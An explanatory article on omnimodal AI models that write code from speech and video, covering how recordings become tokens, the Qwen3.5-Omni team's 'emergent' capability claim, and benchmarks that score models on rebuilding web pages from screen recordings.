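# Omnimodal models that write code from video: unplanned abilities in multimodal training and how to evaluate them

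## What is an omnimodal model, and what does "emergent" mean?

An omnimodal model is a single AI model that takes text, images, audio and video as input and answers in text and often speech. *OmniFocus* (2026), a paper on making such models more efficient, lists OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen-Omni series among its examples. A vision-language model takes text and images or video frames, but not audio.

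In spring 2026, the Qwen team at Alibaba reported that its omnimodal model Qwen3.5-Omni could write working code from spoken and filmed instructions, and called this an "emergent" capability. "Code from video" can refer to at least three different tasks, and researchers use "emergent" in two largely unrelated ways. Much of an uploaded recording never reaches the model, so this section begins with the parts that do.

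### From a recording to a sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of text fragments such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model computes which token is likely to come next in a sequence, adds it, and repeats. It writes a web page the same way it writes a letter. The list for Qwen3.5-Omni has about 250,000 entries, none of which is a sound or a picture, so sounds and pictures have to be converted before the model can process them.

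*A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual design, which has three parts. An encoder, a neural network specialised in one kind of signal, turns an image or a stretch of sound into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). A projector maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents text. The language model then processes them and the written prompt as one sequence of tokens, where a token may represent a patch of screen or a piece of a word. In most reasoning tasks, tokens from pictures and sound make up over 80% of the sequence. Separate encoders are common but not essential. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes a model that sends images and sound through one shared encoder and answers only in text.

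The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model takes in sound and video. The software resamples the sound to 16,000 measurements a second and converts it into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each band of pitch is over time, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The audio encoder shrinks that chart sixteenfold along the time axis, so each audio token stands for 160 milliseconds and a second of speech becomes 6.25 tokens. A vision encoder handles the video, which arrives as a series of still images, or frames.

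Sound and frames then have to go into a single sequence. *OmniScope* (2026) describes a scheme in which the software cuts the recording into short time windows, puts the picture tokens and sound tokens of each window side by side, and joins the windows in order. Qwen3.5-Omni also receives the time in seconds, as ordinary text, before each chunk of video. Matching sound to frames matters a lot for writing code from video. When somebody says "put this over there" while moving a cursor, "this" means whatever was under the cursor at that moment, and a model can work that out only if it can tell which frame goes with which word.

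### Frame rate and context length

Frame rate is the number of still images the software takes from each second of video. Context length is the number of tokens the model can handle at once. The prompt, the sound, the frames, and any source code the user supplies must all fit within it.

Qwen3.5-Omni has a context length of about 256,000 tokens, which the Qwen team says is enough for more than ten hours of audio, or 400 seconds of 720p video at one frame a second. Audio takes up 6.25 tokens a second, so ten hours is 225,000 tokens. If the 400 video frames fill the whole context, each takes up around 650 tokens, about a hundred times as many as a second of audio. Doubling the frame rate halves the length of video that fits.

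Web pages also take up context. In *Omni2Web* (Han, Xing and colleagues, 2026), two of the 17 models, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Gemma 4 12B, got no score for editing pages from screen recordings because the page and the recording together exceeded their context length.

Sampling video at a low frame rate can miss fast motion. Between two frames a second apart, a menu can open and close without appearing in the model's input. If an event lasts *d* seconds and starts at a random moment, and the software takes *f* frames a second, the chance that at least one frame catches the event is *d* × *f*, up to a maximum of 1. A button that flashes for a fifth of a second has a one-in-five chance of appearing at one frame a second, and is certain to appear at five. If the model has a fixed allowance of frames, longer videos lower the frame rate further. *The Escalator Problem* (2025) gives the case of 64 frames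 spread over five minutes, about one frame every five seconds.

Models miss brief events in videos partly because the software discards frames and partly because the models fail to use the frames they receive. In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about brief events in videos, including screen recordings. They timed the decisive events in a sample of 300 and found that 87.7% lasted a second or less. The best of the 34 models they tested answered 39.6% of the questions correctly under the main settings. Sampling frames more densely improved some models' results, but models also made many errors on videos where human reviewers judged that the sampled frames contained the answer.

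Google says all Gemini models sample video at one frame a second by default, but several of the newer ones also have an "agentic" mode, in which the model chooses moments to inspect and changes the frame rate as it goes. The Qwen team samples at a variable rate. The default rate matters when interpreting a demonstration. At one frame a second, a clip of the game Snake shows a snake that jumps across the board. If a model responds with a Snake game that runs smoothly, it presumably drew the motion from what it learned about the game in text and code, and only some of the rest from the clip.

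### How developers train such a model

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of material. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) note in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that many people were surprised that this leads to abilities such as writing code. The Qwen3.5-Omni team started with an existing language model, Qwen3.5, and kept it fixed while fitting the vision and audio encoders to it. They then trained all the parts together on about 4 trillion tokens, of which nearly half were audio and 0.29 trillion were video with its soundtrack. The last stage added longer recordings.

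Post-training covers everything developers do afterwards to turn this predictor into a usable assistant. One common method is distillation, which trains a model on the answers of another model, its teacher. The Qwen team trained separate teachers for fields that include coding, vision and audio, then trained a single model on their output. This model answered typed questions better than spoken ones, so the team added another round of distillation that used its answers to typed questions as the targets for the same questions asked aloud.

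Reinforcement learning trains a model without giving it an example answer to copy. The model produces attempts, a scoring rule or another model grades them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The Qwen3.5-Omni team used it to train the teacher models, and again at the end to fix faults that appear in long conversations, such as slipping into another language.

A model can learn a skill at any of these stages, so the claim that it was never trained for that skill has to be true of every stage.

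### Three tasks that share a name

Code from video means producing runnable code when the request, or part of it, is given only in a video. The most tightly specified version is rebuilding a web page, as in the 113 tasks of *IWR-Bench* (2025). The model gets a screen recording of someone using a website, along with the site's images and icons under meaningless file names, and has to write code that reproduces the site. Unlike a screenshot, the recording shows what happens when someone clicks, and for a game such as 2048 the model has to infer the rules from watching play. Graders check whether the new page looks like the one in the video (visual fidelity) and whether its buttons and other interactions work (functional correctness). The recording needs no speech because the request is always to reproduce what it shows, so vision-language models can take the test as they are.

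In a different task, the model edits an existing page based on speech and pointing. Han and Xing's team, nine of whose ten members have an Alibaba affiliation, recorded people describing a series of changes while moving the cursor over a page. A typical request is "Move this below that", and a transcript alone often doesn't show what "this" and "that" refer to. Han and colleagues trace the problem to a 1980 system called "Put-That-There". The model receives the page's source code and the recording, and has to return the whole page with only the requested changes made. When one model does all of this, the task is called direct editing. In instruction recovery, the work is split between two models. The first turns the recording into explicit written instructions, and a separate coding model, called the executor, carries them out without seeing the recording. Vision-language models can take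 part here too, but only because the researchers give them a transcript of the speech.

Another task is building something new. The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video* describes a demonstration in which the model made a working Snake game from a spoken description and a video clip. eWeek's *Qwen3.5-Omni Debuts as Alibaba’s Most Advanced Multimodal AI Model Yet* describes another, in which someone held a rough hand-drawn sketch up to a camera and got back a working web page written in React, a common toolkit for building interfaces. This kind of task has no original to match and no existing code to protect. The sketch leaves most decisions to the model, so a grader has to judge whether the result is what the person wanted. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026) likewise classifies systems that start from sketches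 separately from those that rebuild a page from a demonstration video.

All of these are composite tasks, meaning that a model must succeed at several component skills to complete them, but the skills differ. Rebuilding relies on following changes over time. Editing relies on matching a word to a cursor position, then finding the right lines in somebody else's code. Building from a sketch relies on taste and on knowing what such pages usually contain. There is no strong reason to expect a model that does one well to do the others well, and some reason to doubt it, because a model can be much better at one part of a task than at another. In the Omni2Web tests, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the larger version of the model, ranked first at instruction recovery but ninth at direct editing from the same recordings, among the 15 models that completed both. Han and colleagues also caution that their results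 do not represent open-ended software work. A poor editing score therefore does not refute the sketch demonstration, which is itself no evidence about editing.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

When Krakauer and colleagues went through the research on language models, they found the word "emergent" attached to two different things.

One meaning of "emergent" is unplanned: the model can do something that its developers say they did not train it to do. Examples in the literature include legal reasoning and the use of analogies. Similarly, a person who has learned to read and to cook might follow a written recipe correctly on the first try, without ever having been taught to follow recipes.

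The other is threshold emergence, where an ability stays near zero in smaller models and rises sharply beyond some scale. This usage goes back to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Three-digit addition is a standard example. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) compares such jumps to a phase transition in physics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the objection that the jumps may come from all-or-nothing scoring, which can make steady improvement look sudden.

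An ability can be emergent in one of these senses without the other. If each larger model in a series follows recipes slightly better than the last, and no developer trained for it, the ability is unplanned but has no threshold. If a developer fills the training data with addition exercises, and the small models still fail while the large one succeeds, there is a threshold even though the ability was planned. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a related criticism of the 2022 definition, which it says gives the false impression that only sudden abilities count. It adds a thought experiment in which developers build only large models. The abilities would still exist, but nobody would know how small models would have performed.

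(Krakauer and colleagues themselves would keep the word for something stricter than either. In the study of complex systems, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a new and much shorter description of it works, as fluid dynamics does for a crowd of molecules. On their view neither surprise nor a jump on a benchmark is enough.)

The two senses require different evidence. Showing that an ability is unplanned requires knowing what went into every stage of training, while showing a threshold requires testing a family of models of different sizes on the same task. The Decoder reports the Qwen team's claim that nobody specifically trained the model to code from video, which is a claim about an unplanned ability. The same article attributes the skill to "native multimodal scaling", which suggests threshold emergence, but finding a skill in a large model does not show that the smaller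 ones lacked it.

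## What did the Qwen team claim, and what did it measure?

Alibaba released Qwen3.5-Omni at the end of March 2026, and the Qwen team published the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* in April. The team mentions code from video three times in the report. In the abstract, it writes that it "observed the emergence of a new capability in omnimodal models", which it names Audio-Visual Vibe Coding. ("Vibe coding" is slang for making software by telling a model what you want and largely trusting what it writes.) In the introduction, it adds that the model produces executable code "without external orchestration", meaning that no outside program passes the sound to a transcriber and the transcript to a separate coding model. In the conclusion, it lists "audio-visual code generation" among the model's abilities without calling it emergent.

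The Qwen team claims that a single model can take speech and video and return code that runs, and that omnimodal models could not do this before. The claim that made the headlines, that nobody trained the model to do this, does not appear in the main text of the technical report, unless "emergent" is meant to imply it. That claim comes from The Decoder, which attributes it to the Qwen team.

The introduction to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* groups writing code from video with web search and function calls (requests the model sends to other software) as agentic behaviour. The team says it worked on tool use for this version, so it planned at least some of these abilities. Writing code from video is the only one it calls emergent.

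### The demonstrations

The team published several demonstration videos with the launch. Dogra (2026), in *Qwen3.5-Omni is here! Scaling up to a Native Omni-modal AGI*, describes four of them, in which the model captions a video, codes from a video, holds a conversation despite interruptions, and speaks in different styles and moods. Dogra says that in the coding video, the model writes or revises code to follow technical instructions given in a recording. According to The Decoder, the flagship Plus version made the Snake game.

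Only eWeek describes the sketch demonstration, as one of several "real-world tests", and the article does not name the people who ran them. After the model turned the hand-drawn sketch into a web page, the user asked aloud for larger buttons or a different layout, and the model changed the code. This is easier than producing a whole program from one recording, because the user sees each result and can correct it.

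eWeek also describes the changes as happening in real time, which is hard to square with a statement from Qwen that the same article quotes. According to that statement, code from video is available through the Offline API. Alibaba sells access to the model in two forms, which Dogra describes: an offline service, where a developer submits a request and gets an answer, and a separate real-time service for live audio and video chat. Someone could imitate a live session by sending short clips one after another, or the reporter may have merged two features. Either way, the sketch story deserves less weight than the Snake game.

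Outsiders can try to repeat the demonstrations only through Alibaba's own services. The Decoder notes that Alibaba did not publish the model's weights, which would let others run their own copy, although it did publish those of the previous model, Qwen3-Omni. If an outside tester gets a worse Snake game than the one in the video, they cannot tell whether the model is unreliable or the service has changed since March.

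### What one working game can prove

The Snake video is good evidence that the model can produce a working game from a recording. That may be enough for somebody who only wants to know whether the ability exists.

A launch video is very weak evidence about how often the model succeeds. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten and its developers make twenty attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and one success is enough for a launch video. Nothing in the coverage suggests that the Qwen team chose the best of many takes, but readers can't rule it out because neither the press accounts nor the main text of the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives the number of attempts.

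Even if the team tried only once and the game worked, that would be weak evidence of reliability. One success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten successes in ten attempts would rule out rates below 74%. Measuring reliability requires repeated attempts, which are most of what a benchmark provides.

The choice of game also matters, because a model that already knows Snake from text and code may barely need the clip. A tester could find out what the clip contributed by making the request three times, with the speech alone, with the silent clip alone, and with both. If the speech alone produces an equally good game, the demonstration shows coding by voice, which has little to do with video. A stricter test would include an unusual rule in the clip, such as a snake that shrinks when it eats, without the speaker mentioning it. If the finished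 game followed that rule, the model very likely used the video.

### The nearest things the team measured

The most featured number in the launch coverage was 215, the count of audio and audio-visual tests on which the Plus version supposedly set a new record. The Decoder breaks it down into 156 translation tasks and 43 speech recognition tasks, each for a particular language, plus eight broader speech recognition benchmarks, five audio benchmarks and three audio-visual ones. So 199 of the 215 are translation or transcription tasks, and none of them tests writing code from video.

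The count also seems to include only tests that Plus won. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* compares Plus with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on eight audio-visual tests. Plus scored higher on three, which matches the three in the count, and Gemini scored higher on the other five.

None of the result tables in the technical report cover writing code from audio or video. The closest tests measure some of the component skills separately, and a selection of those scores follows.

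| Skill | Test | Plus | Flash (smaller version) | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code from typed problems | LiveCodeBench v6 | 65.6 | 56.6 | 67.1 (Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct) |
| Reading text that appears in a video | MME-VideoOCR | 77.0 | 70.5 | 74.2 (Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct) |
| Answering spoken questions about a video | Qualcomm IVD | 68.5 | 66.3 | 66.2 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Using tools on tasks with sound and images | OmniGAIA | 57.2 | 33.9 | 68.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

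LiveCodeBench is a collection of written programming problems. Qwen3.5-Omni scored only 1.5 points lower on it than Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct, a vision-language model from the same family. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives no margin of error for either score. The team seems to have added audio input without losing much of the model's ability to code. This makes the Snake game more believable, because a model that could not program well from text would be unlikely to do so from a video.

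The model received every LiveCodeBench problem as text. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives no coding score for spoken problems, so it doesn't show whether the extra round of distillation closed the gap between typed and spoken coding requests. The team could easily have tested this by reading the LiveCodeBench problems aloud to the model, which would have isolated the effect of speech without video.

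OmniGAIA is closer to code from video in one respect, since the model has to use what it sees and hears, not only describe it. Plus trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by 11.7 points on this test, the widest gap in the eight audio-visual comparisons in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*. The team didn't prompt the models to reason first, and it used another model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, to grade the answers, so its figures may not match OmniGAIA scores from groups that used different settings.

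Plus beat Flash by 23 points on OmniGAIA, compared with 9 on LiveCodeBench. Plus made the Snake game, so somebody using Flash may not get the same result.

Multiplying the component scores gives a nearly meaningless estimate for the composite task. Scores of 68.5% for hearing and seeing and 65.6% for coding multiply to about 45%. The true rate could be a good deal higher for a simple Snake game, which needs much less clever programming than a typical competition-style problem. Neither test covers matching the word "this" to the position of a cursor, so the rate for editing a page could be a good deal lower. Multiplying also treats failures as independent, when a long recording might well make seeing and coding worse at the same time.

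For another of its headline abilities, the team provided a test score as well as a demonstration. It claimed that the model could write detailed, screenplay-like descriptions of videos. The Decoder describes a demonstration in which the model broke a three-minute lion documentary into scenes, with every speaker, cut and sound. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives scores of 64.8 for Plus and 57.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on Omni-Cloze, a captioning test. The test is open to criticism, but it does show how the model performs on material the team did not pick for a video.

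IWR-Bench also offered a partial test of writing code from video. It involves no speech, so it would have covered only the visual half of the claim, but the technical report covers neither half.

### How new was it?

IWR-Bench also shows that writing code from video was not a new idea in 2026, since researchers were already giving vision-language models screen recordings in 2025 and grading the models' code. But the Qwen team calls the capability new only "in omnimodal models", which can take the request as speech.

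Testing this narrower claim means giving the same recordings to other omnimodal models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the obvious candidate, since the team had already run it on eight audio-visual tests, but the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* has no coding comparison with it. The team also lists writing code from video as an advance over Qwen3-Omni, but the result tables give no coding score for that model. Qwen3-Omni may fail completely at the Snake game, or nobody may have tested it, so "new" could mean either that the ability first appeared in Qwen3.5-Omni or that the team first noticed it there.

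*Multi-Agent Game Generation and Evaluation via Audio-Visual Recordings* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes a system that divides a similar job between two models to make small browser games and animations. A text-only coding model writes the program from a written description, and the system runs it in a browser and records the picture and sound. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an earlier Qwen omnimodal model with about 7 billion parameters, then generates comments on the recording. The coding model uses these comments and any error messages to write a better version. Nobody is at the keyboard during the recording, so each game has to include code that plays it automatically.

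The original request is in writing and the recording shows the system's own attempt, so this isn't quite code from video. But it still requires connecting what happens in a video to changes in code, and it is the sort of external orchestration that the Qwen team says its model doesn't need. Jolicoeur-Martineau observes that the best omnimodal models of the time still trailed the best text models in reasoning and following instructions.

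The evidence for this comes from a test of the omnimodal model as a judge. Jolicoeur-Martineau showed it recordings of a working animation and a broken one, which could be just a black screen, and asked which was better. When the system used the model's verdict directly, the working animation won only 9% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance. When a text model, Qwen3-32B, reviewed the omnimodal model's response and made the final choice, the figure rose to 90%. Having the omnimodal model describe each recording separately before comparing them raised it to 99%. So the omnimodal model's responses evidently contained useful information about what it had seen, but it could not reliably draw the right conclusion.

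Jolicoeur-Martineau then tested the whole system with nine coding models on five games and five animations. The final version beat the first draft in about 65% of comparisons, so the process as a whole helped. But the feedback from the recordings apparently made almost no difference. Across 10,080 comparisons, the odds of winning were only 1.01 times as high for programs made with that feedback as for those made without it. Writing several first drafts and keeping the best one raised the odds by a factor of 1.32.

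The paper's explanation is that coding models, unlike people, make poor use of audio-visual feedback. That may be right, but the experiment can't rule out that the feedback itself was not very good. The same small model that preferred broken animations wrote the comments. It also helped judge the finished programs, so any improvement it failed to detect might not have appeared in the results.

Qwen3.5-Omni has hundreds of billions of parameters and a much newer language model at its core, so the weakness of a 7-billion-parameter predecessor is little evidence of what it can do. But that weakness suggests a way to test the Qwen team's claim. If one model can now do both the watching and the coding, it should do at least as well alone as when it watches the recording and passes written instructions to a separate coding model. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* does not include this comparison,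 though Han and Xing's team later made one with Omni2Web.

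## How well can models rebuild a web page from a recording?

Rebuilding an existing page is the easiest video-to-code task to grade because the output can be compared with the original. At least four research groups have published tests of this task since September 2025. None of the tests included Qwen3.5-Omni, so they provide only indirect evidence about the visual half of the Qwen team's claim.

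### How a test runs

*IWR-Bench*, the oldest of the four, illustrates the procedure. Annotators carried out small tasks on live websites, such as filtering a shop's products by brand, sorting them by price and adding one to the cart. They recorded the screen while a browser extension logged every action. Afterwards they described each action in words and marked the ones that visibly changed the page. For some actions they also wrote an assertion, a statement that should be true once the action is done, such as "a message has appeared". The average recording lasts 35 seconds and contains about nine actions.

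The model under test gets the recording plus one large image that shows all the site's pictures and icons. It returns a single HTML file containing all the styling and program code. Where the original site would request something from a server, the model has to simulate the response with fixed data.

A program then opens the file in a browser and tries the logged actions in order. It finds each button from its description, so a button that has shifted a little still counts. An action fails if the program can't find the button, or if Gemini 2.5 Pro compares screenshots from before and after and judges the assertion false. The functional score is the percentage of actions that succeed. The score is lenient because only 403 of the 1,001 actions have an assertion. Any other action succeeds if the program can perform it, so a button that does nothing can earn a point.

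To score appearance, the program takes a screenshot after each successful action that should visibly change the page, and compares it with the original. Half of the visual score comes from software that measures how similar the text and layout are, and half from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gives marks out of 100. States that the new page never reached don't count, so a page on which most buttons fail can still score well for appearance.

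GPT-5 did best of the 28 models, with 24.39 for function and 64.25 for appearance. The combined score gives function a weight of 0.7 and appearance 0.3:

0.7 × 24.39 + 0.3 × 64.25 = 36.35

GPT-5's combined score was 61.85 on pages where the user only scrolls, about 35 on pages with filters, tabs or multi-step forms, and 25.26 on calculators, puzzles and games. On the shop task, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced the filter and the sorting, but its cart didn't work. GPT-5's product list never appeared, possibly because the site had so many images. Because the program works through the actions in order, when an early action fails, every later action that depends on it can fail too.

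### The tests of 2026

A model may have seen a real website in training, and could then rebuild part of it from memory. In *WebVR*, Dai, Lai and colleagues (2026) avoided this by inventing 175 pages. They had a model describe showcase videos of real sites, and had other models rewrite each description for a different line of business. Five models then built a page from each new description, and the best attempt became the page to copy. No model could have trained on these pages before the test came out. But a current model wrote each page, which probably makes it easier for models to copy than a professional designer's work.

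Each WebVR page has its own rubric of 32 to 248 yes-or-no statements about details such as alignment, colours and hover effects. A judge model, Kimi-K2.5, uses a recording of the rebuilt page and its code to mark each statement true or false. The browser only scrolls and hovers during that recording, so "interaction" in WebVR doesn't include clicking. Kimi-K2.5 also scored highest of the 19 models tested, satisfying 79.14% of the statements, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 78.49%.

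In *Video2Code*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) present WebVideo2Code-Bench, which tests clicks, typing, selections and scrolling on 85 pages from public websites and 76 synthetic ones. They cut each recording into clips with one user action each. For every clip, a verifier model chooses the action on the rebuilt page that best matches the one in the clip, performs it, and judges whether the right change followed. On the real pages, if an action can't be carried out, the browser reloads the page and tries again from the start, so one early fault affects the score less than in IWR-Bench. Kimi-K2.6 had the best functional score, 73.14 on the real pages and 71.27 on the synthetic ones.

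*AnimWeb-Bench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on web animations that play without user input, such as photos rotating into place or headlines appearing letter by letter. It uses recordings of the opening seconds of 124 pages from Awwwards, a web design showcase. The software scores static appearance on frames where the page has settled. To score motion, it tracks each component from frame to frame and compares its position, size, speed and appearance with the original. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the 14 models on all eight measures.

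| Test | Pages | Best model | Appearance | Function or motion | What the last score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *IWR-Bench* | 113 tasks on 100 real sites | GPT-5 | 64.25 | 24.39 | Replayed actions that succeed |
| WebVR | 175 synthetic | Kimi-K2.5 | 87.44 | 60.10 | Checklist items on hover, scrolling and motion |
| WebVideo2Code-Bench, real | 85 | Kimi-K2.6 | 86.11 | 73.14 | Replayed actions that succeed |
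| WebVideo2Code-Bench, synthetic | 76 | Kimi-K2.6 | 92.45 | 71.27 | Replayed actions that succeed |
| AnimWeb-Bench | 124 real | GPT-6 Astra | 0.70 to 0.88 | 0.30 to 0.45 | How closely moving parts follow the original |

Scores from different rows can't be compared directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's functional score was 20.51 on IWR-Bench and 61.81 on the real pages of WebVideo2Code-Bench. Retries and filtering probably explain some of the difference, since Xu, Yang and colleagues dropped recordings with unstable pages or ambiguous actions. Because one model's score can triple from one benchmark to another, the rise from GPT-5's 24 to Kimi-K2.6's 73 is poor evidence of progress.

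Comparing two generations of a model on the same test is fairer. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the function score on WebVideo2Code-Bench rose from 61.81 to 71.64 on real pages, but only from 56.17 to 58.30 on synthetic ones. The newest models in the table, including GPT-6 Astra, appear only in AnimWeb-Bench, which doesn't test clicking, so these papers don't show how well they do on function.

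### Is function still behind appearance?

In every row of the table, the score for function or motion is lower than the score for appearance. But the difference means little when one is a similarity score and the other is a success rate. Most software rates two unrelated pages as somewhat similar if both have dark text on a white background, while a button that doesn't work scores zero. Zhang and colleagues give the same warning about their own two sets of scores.

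The WebVR checklist is better evidence because every category uses the same unit, a statement that is either true or false. Across the 19 models, the average is about 71% for overall look, 73% for menus and footers, 57% for the layout of individual sections, and 40% for interaction and motion. (These averages come from the results table. The paper's text gives 43% for section layout and slightly different figures for the other categories.) The score for motion may be lower because those statements are harder to satisfy, which is roughly what it means for function to lag behind appearance.

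On the real pages of WebVideo2Code-Bench, GPT-5.5 scored 86.99 for appearance, slightly above Kimi-K2.6, but 60.23 for function, 13 points below Kimi-K2.6. A copy's appearance is therefore weak evidence that it works. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages*, found a similar pattern in pages that models built from screenshots.

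Appearance and motion scores in AnimWeb-Bench may not be directly comparable, so it is safer to compare each score across different kinds of page. The models averaged 0.33 for speed of movement on pages where things only appear or fade in, and 0.19 on pages where things travel across the screen. All four motion scores were also lower for pages with travelling parts than for pages where parts only change size, colour or content, while scores for still appearance barely differed. So motion itself is hard to copy. Zhang and colleagues also point out that human reviewers, comparing each model with a baseline model, preferred it less often for motion than for looks, but this is weaker evidence because people may just find it hard to choose between two animations.

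Function still lags, though the best models now get most single actions right on ordinary pages. A model can do that and still get few pages entirely right. If 73% of actions succeed and failures are independent, a page with nine actions works completely about 6% of the time (0.73⁹). Failures surely cluster on difficult pages, so the true share must be higher, but we can't tell how much higher from an average over actions.

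The tested models most closely related to Qwen3.5-Omni are vision-language models from the Qwen3.5 family, and they score well below the best models. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B-Thinking scored 78.01 for appearance and 43.21 for function on the real pages of WebVideo2Code-Bench. Qwen3.5-Omni was trained differently and could do better or worse, but nothing in these results suggests that a page it rebuilt from a recording would usually work.

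### Missed events and faulty code

When a menu in a rebuilt page doesn't open, the model either missed the menu opening in the recording or wrote faulty code for it. In the first case, the model needs more frames or needs to use them better. In the second, it needs to program better or test its own work.

Xu, Yang and colleagues inspected 220 failures by hand. In 64.1% of them, the parts of the page were present but behaved wrongly, for example a tab that did nothing or a selection that changed the wrong area. Another 24.1% had missing or misplaced structure, 5.9% did not display properly, 5.0% had layout faults, and the rest were unclear. These categories describe faults in the page, not their causes, so the failures in the largest group may not all be coding errors. A tab could also do nothing because the model failed to detect the click in the recording.

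Their method gives indirect evidence about the cause. They trained Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6V to process the recording in two passes. In the first, the model scans the whole video coarsely and lists the periods when the user seems to be doing something. A clipping tool extracts those periods, and the model processes the clips at a higher frame rate (three frames a second in training) before writing the page. Each clip has to show the page before, during and after the action, because the code has to turn one state into the other. If the user has to scroll down to see the result, the clip includes the scrolling.

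To make training examples, the team had an automated browser operate web pages. A thin bar at the bottom of the screen changed colour at each action to mark its exact time. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the target answers, including the finished code. After filtering, 12,000 examples remained.

Before training, GLM-4.6V scored 29.85 for function on the real pages. The trained model scored 47.84 with the clipping tool switched off and 61.99 with it on, so training added about 18 points and the second look provided by the tool added about 14. Without the tool, about 52% of actions failed. Using it fixed a little over a quarter of those failures, presumably ones where the model had missed an event.

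That figure may be too high, since the team switched off a tool that the model had learned to rely on. A fairer comparison would train another model on the same pages without the tool. The gain also may not carry over to other pages, since training and the tool together raised the function score on the synthetic set only from 53.59 to 58.06. The remaining failures are not all coding errors, because the model can also pick the wrong stretches of the recording or misread the right ones.

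Zhang and colleagues separated the two causes more directly with coding agents, which are models that can run commands, open files and revise their work before answering. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, did worse than the same model answering in one go when both had the same fixed frames, two for each second of video. The agent beat the single answer on all eight measures, by 8% to 22%, when it had the video file and could pick its own frames, so the choice of frames evidently mattered.

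OpenAI's Codex got less out of the video at first, probably because it often shrank several frames into one contact sheet and looked only at that, as its logs show. When Zhang and colleagues told it to open each frame at full size as well, every score rose by 7% to 22%. They then gave it a tool to record its own page and compare the result with the original. The four motion scores rose by a further 4% to 7%, while the appearance scores hardly changed. Viewing the original frames at full size fixed errors of perception, while watching its own page helped Codex fix errors it couldn't detect by reading the code. The researchers wrote the instruction about full-size frames after studying Codex on these same pages, so they treat the result as a diagnosis and don't claim to have found a better method.

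GPT-6 Astra received only the fixed frames, around a dozen for a typical six-second recording, and still beat every model that took the video directly. Working from frames may therefore not be the main obstacle. A stronger model evidently extracts more information from the same frames, or better infers what happens between them. Still, a dozen frames are too few to show exactly how a photo speeds up and slows down, which may be part of why GPT-6 Astra's lowest score was for speed.

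Models can also write code that breaks a page when they have no recording to misread. In *VideoVIBE*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 700 interactive pages that seven AI systems had built from written descriptions. People recorded themselves using the pages, and annotators confirmed 6,338 faults, about nine per page. Poor motion and confusing visual emphasis were the most common, followed by contradictory content, features that didn't work, and pages that changed to the wrong state. Some of these are design faults, so the count doesn't measure how well the pages functioned.

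The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-30B scored about 60% higher than the standard version on both overall look and interaction and motion. Dai and colleagues note that the score for look rose by 20 points and the score for interaction and motion by less than 8, and conclude that planning alone won't fix interaction. But the interaction score gained fewer points because it started lower.

Both causes are clearly at work, but neither the error counts nor the second-look result can show how much each contributes. A cleaner experiment would give the model the recording and a correct written list of every action and its effect, so that any remaining failures would be coding errors.

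### How an automatic judge can mislead

In three of the four rebuilding tests, a model does at least part of the scoring. To check how reliable such scoring is, Dai and colleagues asked five interface experts to choose the better of two rebuilt pages in 50 cases, and compared their choices with those of three judge models. Without a checklist, the judges gave high, tightly bunched scores and agreed with the experts only 59% to 67% of the time on average, depending on whether they saw the code, the recording or both. Agreement by chance would be about 50%. With the checklist, agreement rose to between 77% and 87%. Judges that read only the code could give high scores to pages that came up blank in the browser.

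The WebVR abstract reports 96% agreement, which Kimi-K2.5 reached as the judge when given the checklist, the code and the recording. That is 48 of 50 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 99%. The other two judges reached 86% and 78% under the same conditions. Kimi-K2.5 also graded its own pages, and even a slight bias toward them could explain its first place. It led Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.65 points, and the overall score varied by about half a point between runs, so it is safer to call the leading models tied.

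In *IWR-Bench*, three PhD students watched the program operate 100 rebuilt pages and found three mistakes, mostly caused by buttons with identical names. Five students also rated 60 pages, and the rank correlation between their ratings and the automatic scores (where 1 means identical order) was 0.57 for appearance and 0.65 overall. These correlations are moderate and probably overstate the agreement, because the team chose the weights in its formulas to maximise agreement on those same 60 pages.

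For WebVideo2Code-Bench, human reviewers agreed with the verifier on whether an action had worked in 96.0% of sampled cases. They agreed less about appearance, with visual scores differing by 10 points or more for about 30% of the actions that both counted as successful. AnimWeb-Bench uses measuring software to score pages. Five annotators made 400 comparisons between pages, and the rank correlations between their judgments and the eight automatic scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.74.

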